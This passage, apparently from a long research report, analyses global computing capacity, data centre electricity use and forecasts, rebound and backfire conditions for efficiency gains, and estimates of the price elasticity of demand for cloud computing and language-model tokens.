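| Machines | 60 technologies of all kinds | AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei |
| Period | 1986–2007 | since 2022, with some designers added later |
| Unit of computing | instructions per second | 8-bit operations per second, in H100 equivalents |
| Status of the machines | installed | delivered, though not always running yet |
| Growth per year | 58% (general-purpose) | 160% (8-bit computing power) |

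Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. An H100 can do about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations per second, so the total is at least 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. That is about 150 times the 2007 figure for instructions on all types of processor, but the two series can't be joined into one curve because 8-bit operations don't convert into instructions at a fixed rate.

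The growth rates also don't show that world computing capacity is growing faster than it used to. Epoch AI tracks a single product during a boom, while Hilbert and López's figure averages a range of machines over 21 years. Even in their data, capacity grew much faster in specialised chips than in general-purpose computers. Epoch AI doesn't measure the growth of the billions of phones, PCs and ordinary servers that a count of all processors today would include. The AI series is better for questions about AI, but it's too short to show a long-run trend.

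### Could stored data fill the Earth?

In Scientific American's *How Much Information Can Earth Hold?*, the physicist César Hidalgo compared the world's stored information with the most the planet could physically hold. Using a formula by Seth Lloyd, he calculated a capacity of about 10<sup>56</sup> bits. He estimated that the Earth now contains about 10<sup>44</sup> bits, mostly in living things. Texts, pictures and videos accounted for only 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits in 2007, a figure he took from Hilbert and López. If people added 10<sup>21</sup> bits every year, he wrote, filling the planet would take much more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

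The arithmetic is right (it would take about 10<sup>35</sup> years), but it assumes that people never add more per year than they do now. If storage kept growing by 23 per cent a year from its 2007 level, it would reach 10<sup>56</sup> bits in about 385 years. That capacity is also purely theoretical, because reaching it would require turning all the Earth's matter into radiation at roughly a billion degrees. At one bit per atom, the Earth would hold about 10<sup>50</sup> bits, and storage would reach that level about 70 years earlier at the same growth rate.

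In *The Information Catastrophe* (2020), the physicist Vopson made the opposite assumption. He started from an annual production of about 10<sup>21</sup> bits and assumed it would grow by 20 per cent a year. At that rate, producing the bits would take more power than the world uses today after about 300 years, and the number of bits would exceed the number of atoms on Earth after about 350. Digital information would make up more than half of the Earth's mass after about 500 years.

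The dates depend far more on the growth rate than on the starting point. IDC's figure for data created in 2020 is about 500 times Vopson's, but using it would bring the first date forward by only 34 years. If production grew by 10 per cent a year, it would take about 700 years to reach 10<sup>50</sup> bits, and at 5 per cent almost 1,400.

Vopson's power estimate assumes that each bit takes only the Landauer minimum of energy. A year's production of 10<sup>21</sup> bits would then need about three joules, roughly enough to lift an apple three metres. By this arithmetic, producing bits would take as much power as the world now uses, about 19 trillion watts, after some 260 years, a little sooner than Vopson calculated. Real devices use far more energy per bit, so power would become a problem earlier unless efficiency kept improving. The Landauer minimum also applies to erasing bits rather than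 creating information, so it comes into play when a device clears old data to make room.

The claim about mass is the weakest. It depends on Vopson's own conjecture that a stored bit has a mass of kT ln 2 / c<sup>2</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup> kilograms at room temperature. No experiment has confirmed this. If it were true, half the Earth's mass would correspond to about 10<sup>62</sup> bits, which is a million times more than the whole planet could hold according to Lloyd's formula.

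Cost would probably stop the growth long before physical limits did. Suppose the world spends a thousandth of its income on storage, the amount stored grows by 20 per cent a year, and the price per bit falls by 10 per cent a year. Spending on storage then rises by 8 per cent a year. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, storage would take up all of the world's income in less than 150 years. Buyers would cut back well before then, by deleting more or recording less. Growth of 20 per cent a year could last even that long only if the price per bit kept falling almost as fast as the quantity rose.

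## Have more efficient computers used less electricity?

Computers have become far more efficient, but their total electricity use has not fallen. Data centres came closest to cutting theirs. In 2018 they did about 6.5 times as much work as in 2010 and used only 6 per cent more electricity. Their electricity use has more than doubled since then, partly because several of the savings that had kept it nearly flat could be made only once.

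### Computation divided by efficiency

Bashir and colleagues start from an identity:

E = D / e

E is the electricity that computers use in a year, D the number of computations they do, and e the number of computations per kilowatt-hour. If D grows at a yearly rate g<sub>D</sub> and e at a rate g<sub>e</sub>, electricity use grows at a rate g<sub>E</sub>:

1 + g<sub>E</sub> = (1 + g<sub>D</sub>) / (1 + g<sub>e</sub>)

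Electricity use falls only if efficiency grows faster than computation. Hilbert and López found that the capacity of general-purpose computers grew by 58 per cent a year from 1986 to 2007. The table combines that rate with the original and revised versions of Koomey's law.

| Efficiency doubles every | Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in electricity use per year | Electricity use after ten years |
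|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years | 55.5% | about 2% | × 1.2 |
| 2.6 years | 30.5% | about 21% | × 6.7 |

Efficiency almost kept up with computing capacity at the earlier rate of improvement, but at the later, slower rate, the same growth in capacity would have multiplied electricity use nearly sevenfold in a decade.

Neither row measures how much electricity computers used. Hilbert and López measured what machines could do at full load, but people used general-purpose computers less than a tenth of the time. Electricity use therefore depends heavily on how long machines stay on and how much they draw when idle. Efficiency in typical use can also improve faster than peak efficiency, as it did from 2008 to 2016. The machines in use are also older than the ones on sale. If efficiency doubles every 2.6 years and the average machine is 2.6 years old, the installed machines are about half as efficient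 as new ones.

Researchers usually estimate the total electricity use of data centers from the bottom up. They use sales figures and typical lifetimes to work out how many servers of each type are running, multiply each count by that type's average power, and add storage and network equipment. They then multiply the sum by power usage effectiveness to account for cooling and other overhead.

### The plateau of 2010 to 2018

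The best-known estimate of this kind is by Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*. They found that the world's data centres used 194 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2010 and 205 in 2018, about 1 per cent of the world's electricity. One of the authors, Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, summarises what changed over those eight years:

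| | Change, 2010–2018 |
|---|---|
| Storage capacity | × 26 |
| Internet traffic of data centres | × 11 |
| Compute instances | × 6.5 |
| Physical servers | × 1.3 |
| Power usage effectiveness | × 0.75 |
| Electricity use | × 1.06 |

A compute instance is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer, and one physical server can run several at once. Sharing servers this way explains much of the plateau. Each server ran five times as many instances in 2018 as in 2010, so operators needed only 30 per cent more servers. Better cooling and power supply cut total electricity use by a quarter, which cancelled out the extra servers (1.3 × 0.75 is 0.98). The total in the table implies that computing equipment, including storage and networks, used about 8 per cent more electricity per server.

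Electricity use per instance fell by about 20 per cent a year, which Koomey describes as much faster than improvement in other key sectors of the economy. However, the amount of computation per instance can vary. According to a passage from the paper quoted by IFLScience, a typical server's electricity use per computation fell to a quarter of its 2010 level, mainly because of better processors and lower idle power. If each instance did more computing in 2018 than in 2010, the 6.5-fold rise in instances understates the growth in computation.

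The plateau surprised forecasters. Data centres' consumption had grown by 27 per cent in the five years before it began, from 153 TWh in 2005. Bashir and colleagues recount that in 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency told Congress that data centres' energy use would double if trends continued, but American use was nearly flat from 2008 to 2014. Data Center Dynamics reported that Masanet and colleagues criticised "simplistic" forecasts that the world's data centres would use three or four times as much energy within a decade, faulting the forecasts for extrapolating the demand for services and ignoring efficiency.

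Those forecasts may still prove roughly right. Masanet and colleagues thought that available efficiency measures could hold data centres' electricity use steady through the next doubling of demand. But by 2025, data centres were using 2.4 times as much electricity as in 2018.

### Why the plateau ended

American data centres used 58 TWh of electricity in 2014 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Growth averaged about 7 per cent a year up to 2018 and 18 per cent a year over the next five years (Mercom India, *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*). The laboratory attributes most of the increase since 2017 to AI servers.

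*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) uses International Energy Agency figures to report that growth in computers' electricity use worldwide sped up to about 12 per cent a year from 2017. At that rate, use would have risen about 1.8-fold in five years. Sharma gives a 2.5-fold rise between 2016 and 2022. Estimates can differ this much because they come from models rather than meter readings.

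Some of the earlier savings could not continue. Suppose ten servers each run at 10 per cent of capacity and draw 60 per cent of their maximum power when idle. If power rises evenly with load, each draws 64 per cent of its maximum, so together they use the same power as 6.4 fully loaded servers. Moving all the work to two servers at 50 per cent load cuts this to 1.6, a saving of 75 per cent. Moving it to a single server at full load would save 38 per cent of the remaining power. After that, consolidation saves nothing more, and in practice operators stop earlier because they need spare capacity for busy periods.

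Cooling has a similar limit, because power usage effectiveness cannot fall below 1. Between 2010 and 2018, improvements in this ratio cut electricity use by about 3.5 per cent a year. Bashir and colleagues put the industry average at about 1.57 and Google's figure at about 1.1. Bringing every data centre to Google's level would save 30 per cent, but growth of 12 per cent a year would cancel that saving in just over three years. Bashir and colleagues also describe the move from small data centres to large cloud sites as a one-time event.

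Better chips and denser storage can keep saving electricity for longer, though chips have improved more slowly since about 2000. AI has added demand for machines that draw a lot of power, and training runs keep them busy, so consolidation can remove less idle time. Slides published by the Environmental Law Institute list rising power draw across all types of server, even as cooling overhead kept falling.

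Dividing the growth in computing power by the growth in energy efficiency gives a rough estimate of the growth in AI's electricity use. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. Chips' energy efficiency has risen by about 44 per cent a year at 16-bit precision and 70 per cent at the lowest precision each chip supports. Dividing 2.6 by 1.44 and by 1.70 gives electricity growth of about 80 and 50 per cent respectively. The IEA estimates that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, which is at the lower end of this range. The comparison is inexact because the periods differ and some of the new chips were not yet running.

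### Forecasts for 2030

Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Its central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the agency's November 2026 scenario, based on governments' stated policies, gave roughly 1,000 TWh. Either figure means growth of about 15 per cent a year. The IEA thinks shortages of grid connections, chips and memory make much faster growth unlikely in the next few years, but it thinks demand could be higher after 2030.

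*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 estimates, puts electricity use by American data centres in 2024 at 192 TWh. That is at the low end of the previous report's range, mainly because of lower figures for GPU shipments and new assumptions about the power that AI servers use when answering requests. The central case for 2030 is 649 TWh, almost 12 per cent of the country's electricity, with a full range of 521 to 843 TWh.

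The American and world forecasts are hard to reconcile. Between 2024 and 2030, electricity use grows by 457 TWh in the Berkeley central case for the United States and by 535 TWh in the IEA's central projection for the whole world. If both were right, the United States would account for about 85 per cent of global growth, leaving little for China, Europe and everyone else. Probably the IEA's total is too low, the Berkeley figure is too high, or both.

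Idle machines are one of the largest sources of uncertainty in the forecast. The Berkeley central case assumes that AI servers draw 20 per cent of their rated power when idle, and that those answering requests run at 20 per cent of capacity in 2030. Raising both figures to 30 per cent adds 133 TWh to the forecast, even with the same number of chips. By comparison, installing 15 per cent fewer AI chips lowers it by 71 TWh.

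### When does an efficiency gain backfire?

Higher efficiency makes computation cheaper, so buyers want more of it. Whether demand grows enough to raise total electricity use depends on electricity's share of the price. Let s be that share and ε the price elasticity of demand, and suppose efficiency rises slightly, say by 1 per cent.

1. Each computation needs 1 per cent less electricity.
2. If other costs stay the same, the price of a computation falls by s per cent.
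3. Buyers respond by using ε × s per cent more computation.
4. Total electricity use therefore changes by (ε × s − 1) per cent.

The rebound is ε × s, and the gain backfires only if:

ε > 1 / s

If electricity is a fifth of the cost of computation, the price elasticity of demand must exceed 5 for efficiency gains to increase electricity use. The threshold may be higher for AI chips. Ho and colleagues' price and electricity costs for the H100 put electricity's share at about 9 per cent, which raises the threshold to 11. The threshold also rises as efficiency improves. If electricity's share starts at 20 per cent and efficiency doubles while other costs stay the same, the share falls to 11 per cent and the threshold rises from 5 to 9.

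Backfire becomes much easier when other costs fall too. Suppose they fall by h per cent for each 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The price then falls by s + h(1 − s) per cent, and the condition becomes:

ε > 1 / (s + h(1 − s))

| Electricity's share of cost (s) | Threshold if other costs stay the same (h = 0) | Threshold if they fall half as fast (h = 0.5) | Threshold if they fall equally fast (h = 1) |
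|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 20% | 5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |

A better cooling system mainly saves electricity, so it is close to the first column and will almost certainly reduce total use. A new generation of chips usually lowers the hardware cost of a computation as well, so it falls between the first and last columns. Software improvements are the most likely to raise total electricity use. An algorithm that needs half as many computations for the same answer halves both the electricity and the chip time, so it belongs in the last column, where any elasticity above 1 is enough to increase the total.

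In the last two columns, part of the extra demand comes from cheaper hardware. An economist studying energy policy might not count that part as rebound, since a rule that improved energy efficiency alone would not cause it. But the same change, such as smaller transistors, often lowers both hardware and energy costs, and buyers respond to the total.

### Is efficiency self-defeating?

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) that efficiency gains can no longer be relied on to limit computing's energy use. They accept that these gains kept data centres' consumption stable in the past, but they think this worked because people have only so many hours to watch videos or read social media, so demand for each new service eventually levelled off. Demand for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering,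 has no such ceiling, because more computation keeps giving better results. Even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, they expect developers would use the gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, list rebound among the ways AI's environmental harm can grow. Sharma found that electricity use at Google and Meta rose in proportion to each company's cumulative revenue from 2016 to 2022, as his model of the Jevons paradox predicts. That is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise steadily over seven years will look roughly proportional.

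The plateau is evidence against backfire, at least before 2018. Without efficiency gains after 2010, electricity use would have grown in line with the number of compute instances. The gains could have increased total use only if, without them, that number would have grown by less than 6 per cent in eight years. Growth that slow is hard to believe because streaming and cloud services spread quickly in those years, even though having to buy many more servers would have slowed it. The gains very probably saved electricity, but the amount is unknown because nobody can observe how much computing people would have done without them.

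Road transport also shows limited rebound. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-run estimate of about 32 per cent. But for manufacturing, the paper cites a review that found too little evidence to assume that efficiency reduces total energy use.

These comparisons apply only partly to computing. A more efficient car costs about as much to build as an ordinary one, so drivers save mainly on fuel and rebound stays low. In computing, the price of the machine has usually fallen along with the electricity needed per computation. He and colleagues give a formula for the break-even point. If energy per unit of activity falls by a fraction η, total use rises only if activity grows by more than η / (1 − η). A 20 per cent saving, for example, is cancelled out by 25 per cent more activity. Energy per compute instance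 fell by about 84 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while the number of instances grew by 550 per cent, slightly more than the break-even figure of about 515 per cent.

AI use has recently grown much faster than that. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If that was true in 2025 and AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity, they would have done the equivalent of about 15 times as many tasks of a fixed kind. This figure is rough because some of the electricity went to training. Major AI companies reported only three times as many active users, so most of the increase came from heavier use. Generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

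This fits what Wiesner and colleagues predicted, but it does not prove that efficiency caused the growth. Models also became more capable, which would have attracted users even at unchanged prices. Cost also limits demand, even without a natural ceiling. A buyer who values an answer at $1 won't pay $10 for longer reasoning that improves it slightly. Wiesner and colleagues name elastic demand as a condition for rebound, but backfire requires an elasticity above the thresholds in the table.

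Where power is scarce, a data centre with a 100-megawatt grid connection and a long queue of customers will use all 100 megawatts whatever chips it contains. More efficient chips let it do more work with the same electricity, so the rebound at that site is 100 per cent. Electricity use can rise further only if companies build more sites because they earn more per megawatt, and this takes years where the grid is full.

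Wiesner and colleagues favour capping or taxing energy use. A cap limits consumption however elastic demand is. A tax has a weaker effect when electricity is a small part of the cost of computation. If electricity is 20 per cent of the cost, a tax that doubled its price would raise the price of computation by 20 per cent, and with an elasticity of 1.5 buyers would use about 24 per cent less computation. With the 9 per cent share for the H100, the reduction would be about 12 per cent.

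Backfire seems unlikely for cooling and other improvements that save only electricity, because it would require an elasticity of 5 or more. It is a reasonable concern for AI chips and software, where an elasticity between 1 and 2 could be enough.

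## How strongly does demand for computation respond to its price?

Over weeks or months, buyers respond only moderately when computation gets cheaper. Recent estimates of the price elasticity of demand for rented cloud machines are mostly between 0.5 and 1. For companies that sell access to the same language model, the best estimate is 1.11, which suggests that demand for language models as a whole is inelastic in the short run. The response over several years is probably stronger, but nobody has measured it.

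### Why prices and sales can mislead

The simplest way to estimate the elasticity is to plot each language model's use against its price. Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues (2026) did this in *State of AI*, a study of 100 trillion tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace. Models that cost 10 per cent less were used only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They concluded that demand is relatively inelastic.

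This comparison ignores quality. Sellers can charge more for better models, and customers also use better models more, so a high price often goes with heavy use. Three models from the study show how large the distortion can be:

| Model | Price per million tokens | Tokens used (Qwen 2 7B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | $0.05 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1.96 | 9,100 |
| GPT-4 | $34.07 | 4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet costs 38 times as much as Qwen 2 7B and is used 9,100 times as much. Treating the two models as points on one demand curve gives an elasticity of −2.5, which would mean that people buy more because the price is higher. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4 gives an elasticity of 2.7. Neither figure measures how demand responds to price, because Qwen 2 7B is a small, weak model and GPT-4 is an old one that cheaper models have overtaken. Across the whole market, differences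 like these can hide most of the effect of price.

Comparing the same market at two dates causes a different problem, because the average price paid can fall even when no individual price changes. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens a day in January 2025 to more than 250 billion in April, while its daily revenue grew from about $85,000 to over $200,000. Revenue per million tokens therefore fell from about $1.70 to 80 cents. Treating that fall as a price cut would give an elasticity of 2.1, but Fradkin calculated revenue at April's prices for the whole period. The average fell because customers shifted towards cheaper models or towards input tokens, which usually cost less than output tokens. Total use grew for other reasons, such as new customers and better models.

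### One seller's demand and the whole market's

A price cut also attracts customers from rival sellers, which adds nothing to total demand. Suppose two companies each sell 100 million tokens a day from the same model, and one cuts its price by 1 per cent and sells 1.5 million more. One million of those tokens come from its rival's customers, and only half a million are additional use. The seller's elasticity is 1.5.

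If both companies cut their prices by 1 per cent, customers have no new reason to switch. Each company sells only the additional half million tokens, so the elasticity of the whole market is 0.5. For sellers of similar size:

market elasticity = seller's elasticity × (1 − d)

Here d is the diversion ratio, the share of a seller's extra sales that comes from rivals. In the example, d is two thirds.

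A company considering a price cut needs to know the elasticity of demand for its own product, while a forecaster predicting how total computation will change when better chips lower everyone's costs needs the market elasticity. The gap between the two widens as the market gets broader, because a seller of one model competes with other sellers of that model, with other models and with other ways of doing the same work.

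### Servers and cloud machines

In *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016) found that demand was extremely inelastic for servers, whether companies bought or rented them, and modestly elastic for public clouds. They concluded that cutting prices is an ineffective way to win market share when demand is inelastic.

Hull and Sattath estimate that the price elasticity of demand for Amazon's rented cloud machines was 1.2 in 2013. Lower cloud prices probably led some companies to rent machines instead of buying servers, so demand for computing as a whole may have been less elastic.

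More recent cloud studies, which Hull and Sattath also cite, found inelastic demand. *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (Jin, Peng and Wang, 2026) estimated average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines. Demand was slightly elastic in only one category of large customers. *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (Brand, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) estimated an elasticity of about 0.5 in a market with on-demand machines, which customers can keep for as long as they need, and cheaper spot machines, which the cloud company can take back at short notice.

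The drop from 1.2 to less than 1 may partly reflect a maturing market. In 2013 many companies had not yet moved to the cloud, so a lower price could still bring in new customers. But the studies also used different data and methods, and none measured demand for computation in general.

Elasticities below 1 are puzzling for a company that sets its own prices. If demand were that inelastic, the company could raise its prices, sell less computation and still take in more money. The most likely reason cloud companies don't do this is that customers would respond more strongly over time. If so, the estimates cover only the initial response.

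### Sellers of the same language model

Demirer and colleagues hold the quality of a language model constant by comparing companies that sell access to the same open model. Any company with enough chips can run an open model, and OpenRouter lists more than 20 sellers for some of them. These sellers often charge very different prices for the same model, although some may offer a slightly altered version, for instance one that uses less precise numbers.

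The data consist of 32,539 observations from 2025. Each one is the number of tokens that one seller processed with one open model on one day. The regression is, in simplified form:

log Q = −ε log P + a log S + b log L + c log C + fixed effects + error

Q is the number of tokens and P is the price of input tokens. S is the seller's speed, L is the delay before the first token of an answer, and C is the longest text the seller accepts. a, b and c measure the effects of these features. Fixed effects are separate constants for each day, model or seller, which remove the influence of anything that is constant within a given day, model or seller.

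| What the fixed effects remove | Elasticity (ε) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between days | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Differences between days and between models | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model's daily demand and each seller's lasting advantages | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The figure of 0.55 still compares good models with bad ones, so it has the same flaw as the plot in *State of AI*. Controlling for differences between models almost doubles the elasticity. The last regression also controls for lasting differences between sellers, such as a reputation for reliability. It measures how a seller's usage changes relative to its rivals' when its price changes relative to theirs.

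The last estimate is the most credible, but it is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the data can't show whether a seller's demand is elastic. The sample also contains less information than its size suggests, because prices rarely change. In a typical week, sellers changed 5.5 per cent of their prices for open models. If that rate holds here, the sample contains only about 250 price changes.

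### Why 1.11 is evidence against short-run backfire

In Demirer and colleagues' framework, competition keeps the price of a token equal to its production cost. Backfire therefore requires a market elasticity above 1 if electricity and all other costs fall equally fast.

The elasticity of 1.11 has been read as evidence against backfire, which requires a market elasticity above 1. The estimate describes individual sellers, and the market elasticity must be smaller because some of a seller's extra tokens come from rivals. If half of them do, the market elasticity is about 0.56. It stays above 1 only if less than a tenth of them do, which is hard to believe when the rivals offer the same model through the same marketplace. Even if the seller's elasticity were 1.5, the top of the confidence interval, the market elasticity would be below 1 if just over a third of the extra tokens came from rivals.

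The last regression can't measure market growth. If every seller of a model halved its price on the same day and total use doubled, the fixed effects would absorb the whole change. The regression also adds rivals' losses to the gains of the seller that cuts its price, so in the example with two companies it would give an elasticity of 2.5, although the seller's own elasticity is 1.5 and the market's is 0.5.

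Automatic routing may inflate the estimate further. OpenRouter's customers can pick a seller themselves or let its software choose, partly on price. If the software split each model's traffic in inverse proportion to the sellers' prices, the regression would give an elasticity of exactly 1 even if no customer ever looked at a price. Such routing moves tokens between sellers without creating any demand.

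Other problems may make the estimate too low. A seller running short of chips may raise its price just when demand is high, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The estimate also seems suspiciously low. By a standard result in economics, a seller facing an elasticity of ε maximizes its profit by charging ε / (ε − 1) times the cost of one more unit, or about ten times that cost when the elasticity is 1.11. Such a markup is implausible when 20 companies sell the same model, so a seller that kept its price high would probably lose many more customers over time. Most of them would go to rivals, though, which would raise the seller's elasticity much more than the market's.

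Demirer and colleagues called these estimates preliminary in 2025. Three of the four authors published a new version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, and its abstract no longer mentions elasticity. A short-run market elasticity below 1 is still the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but the figure could be anywhere from near zero to about 1.

### Do new models create demand?

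New model releases also help separate extra demand from switching between models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern for Claude 4 Sonnet, although many customers kept using its predecessor.

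Some cheap models seem to have created new demand instead of taking it from other models. Fradkin found no drop in the use of comparable models after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and inexpensive but not among the most capable models. Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI released in August 2025, had the clearest effect. It was free to use in Roo Code, a popular programming tool, and was the only major release after which total use on OpenRouter rose unusually fast. Use of the other leading models kept to its previous trends.

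These cases suggest that low prices attract additional use, so the market elasticity is probably well above zero, but they can't show how far above. Some of the new tokens may have come from customers who had previously bought directly from an AI company, which would increase use of OpenRouter without increasing total demand. xAI also arranged partnerships with coding tools, which introduced its model to many programmers. And people may use a free model for tasks they would never pay for, so their response to a price of zero is a poor guide to how they would respond to a price cut from $2 to $1.

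### The questions behind the estimates

| Source | Elasticity | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, servers | extremely inelastic | Do companies buy or rent more servers when prices fall? |
| Jiang and colleagues, Amazon's cloud in 2013 | 1.2 | How much more do customers rent from a young cloud service when it gets cheaper? |
| Jin, Peng and Wang, cited by Hull and Sattath | 0.63–0.94 | How much more do customers use one group of cloud machines when its price falls? |
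| Brand, Castillo and colleagues, cited by Hull and Sattath | about 0.5 | How does price affect demand when customers can choose spot or on-demand machines? |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | 0.05–0.07 | Do cheaper language models have more use, whatever their quality? |
| Demirer and colleagues, days only | 0.55 | Do cheaper sellers have more use, whichever open model they offer? |
| Demirer and colleagues, days and models | 1.08 | Do cheaper sellers of the same model have more use? |
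| Demirer and colleagues, all fixed effects | 1.11 | Does a seller gain use relative to its rivals when its relative price falls? |

None of these studies examined how much total computation grows over several years when all sellers' prices fall and stay low. Forecasters need that elasticity to predict the long-run effects of better chips and algorithms.

### Why the long-run response may be stronger

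A company rarely changes its plans as soon as tokens get cheaper. An online shop's AI assistant will at first answer the same number of questions as before. Over the next year or two, the shop might redesign the assistant to check each customer's past orders before answering, which would use many more tokens. Other companies might start businesses that would have lost money at the old price.

A simple model assumes that buyers close a fixed share λ of the gap each year between their current use and the use they would eventually choose at the new price. After t years, the elasticity is:

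ε<sub>t</sub> = ε<sub>∞</sub> × (1 − (1 − λ)<sup>t</sup>)

Here ε<sub>∞</sub> is the long-run elasticity. If it is 2 and buyers close a quarter of the remaining gap to their long-run demand each year, the measured elasticity is 0.5 after one year, 0.9 after two and 1.4 after four. Demand from the same buyers would therefore look inelastic in a one-year study and elastic in a four-year study.

Cloud customers adjust slowly. Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, studied more than a billion virtual machines used by nearly 100,000 firms. New customers became 33 per cent more productive with the cloud in their first year, but took four years to reach a steady level. This learning also makes elasticity harder to measure, because if a firm gets a third more useful work from each machine, its cost per result falls by a quarter even when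 the list price stays the same.

Jin (2026), in *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare*, studied cloud customers who could move to a better machine from the same company, in the same data centre and product series. Many didn't switch, mainly because of obstacles inside their own organisations. Jin's model estimates that this inertia costs the cloud company 58 per cent of its potential revenue, because customers who moved to better machines would use more computing. Although this figure is modelled rather than observed, it suggests that the early response to a better or cheaper machine can be much smaller than the eventual one.

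Wiesner and colleagues give a further reason to expect strong long-run demand from AI developers. The supply of human writing used to limit how much computation developers could usefully put into training, but a model that learns from its own attempts at a task does not have that limit.

Still, the long-run elasticity isn't certain to exceed 1, because computation is often a small part of a product's cost. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that code that saves a developer an hour is worth far more than the few dollars of tokens needed to write it. If tokens make up 5 per cent of a product's cost, halving their price lowers the total cost by only 2.5 per cent. Even if demand for the product has an elasticity of 2, sales rise by about 5 per cent, and token use rises by the same amount unless the company finds new ways to use tokens. Strong long-run demand therefore depends on companies redesigning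 their products or using computation in place of other inputs, such as staff time.

### Why nobody has isolated the long-run elasticity

A convincing study would need two groups of similar buyers, one of which paid a lower price for several years. But computing prices tend to fall for everyone at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Product quality also changes quickly. A company that uses ten times as many tokens after two years may be responding to the lower price, to better models or to what its staff have learned.

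The data on language models also cover too short a period. Demirer and colleagues had figures for individual sellers starting only in April 2025 and finished their paper that December, eight months later, whereas new cloud customers took four years to settle down.

In 1967 the economist Gregory Chow used a model of gradual adjustment to study demand for early American computers. Such models can estimate a long-run elasticity from yearly figures, but computers were getting cheaper and better while more organisations learned to use them. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how quickly computers would have spread if prices had stayed constant.

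Researchers have no reliable estimate of the price elasticity of demand for computation, so they have to assume one. Pass (2026), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*, expects an elasticity above 1 for AI inference, because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) describes an energy model that uses price elasticities of 0.2 to 0.7, on the grounds that computing costs are small compared with the value of AI services. Demand in that model can still grow quickly as incomes rise, with an income elasticity of up to 2.5 in the fastest-adoption scenarios.

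The choice of elasticity matters a great deal when prices fall far. If the price falls tenfold, use grows 1.6- to 5-fold with an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.7, but more than tenfold with an elasticity above 1. The lower range fits the short-run evidence better, but anyone forecasting the next ten years should try values both above and below 1.

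## Will more efficient AI raise or lower spending on computation?

Spending on computation has risen steeply as AI has become more efficient, so investors who expected cheap models to reduce demand for chips have been wrong so far. Nobody has measured how much of the increase came from lower prices. Better models, investors' money and competition between developers have also pushed spending up. Spending could still fall if use grows more slowly than prices fall.

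### The DeepSeek dispute

In January 2025 investors took notice of V3 and R1, two language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek had trained V3 with about a tenth of the computation used for comparable models. DeepSeek was also about to charge other companies less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude, according to the Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*. Investors reasoned that AI companies would buy fewer chips if they could do the same work with far fewer. On 27 January shares in the chipmaker Nvidia closed down 16.86 per cent. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that the company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had lost in a day.

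Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded the same day by citing the Jevons paradox. As AI became more efficient, he wrote, "we will see its use skyrocket" (Fortune, 2025). But Nvidia's shareholders cared about spending, and lower prices raise spending only if demand is elastic. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) asserts that every tenfold fall in cost expands the AI market more than tenfold, but it doesn't estimate the effect.

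DeepSeek's arrival was a poor test of the question, because most of its rivals left their prices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found only 17 price cuts between 20 January and 16 March 2025 among the 246 paid models listed on the OpenRouter marketplace. DeepSeek and Meta together made eight of them.

### Epoch AI's argument for higher spending

In an essay shortly after the sell-off, Epoch AI agreed with Nadella's conclusion but not his reasoning. Most energy studies find that rebound is too weak to raise total use, so the Jevons paradox proves little about AI. Epoch AI instead bases its argument on a performance effect in training and a substitution effect in the use of finished models.

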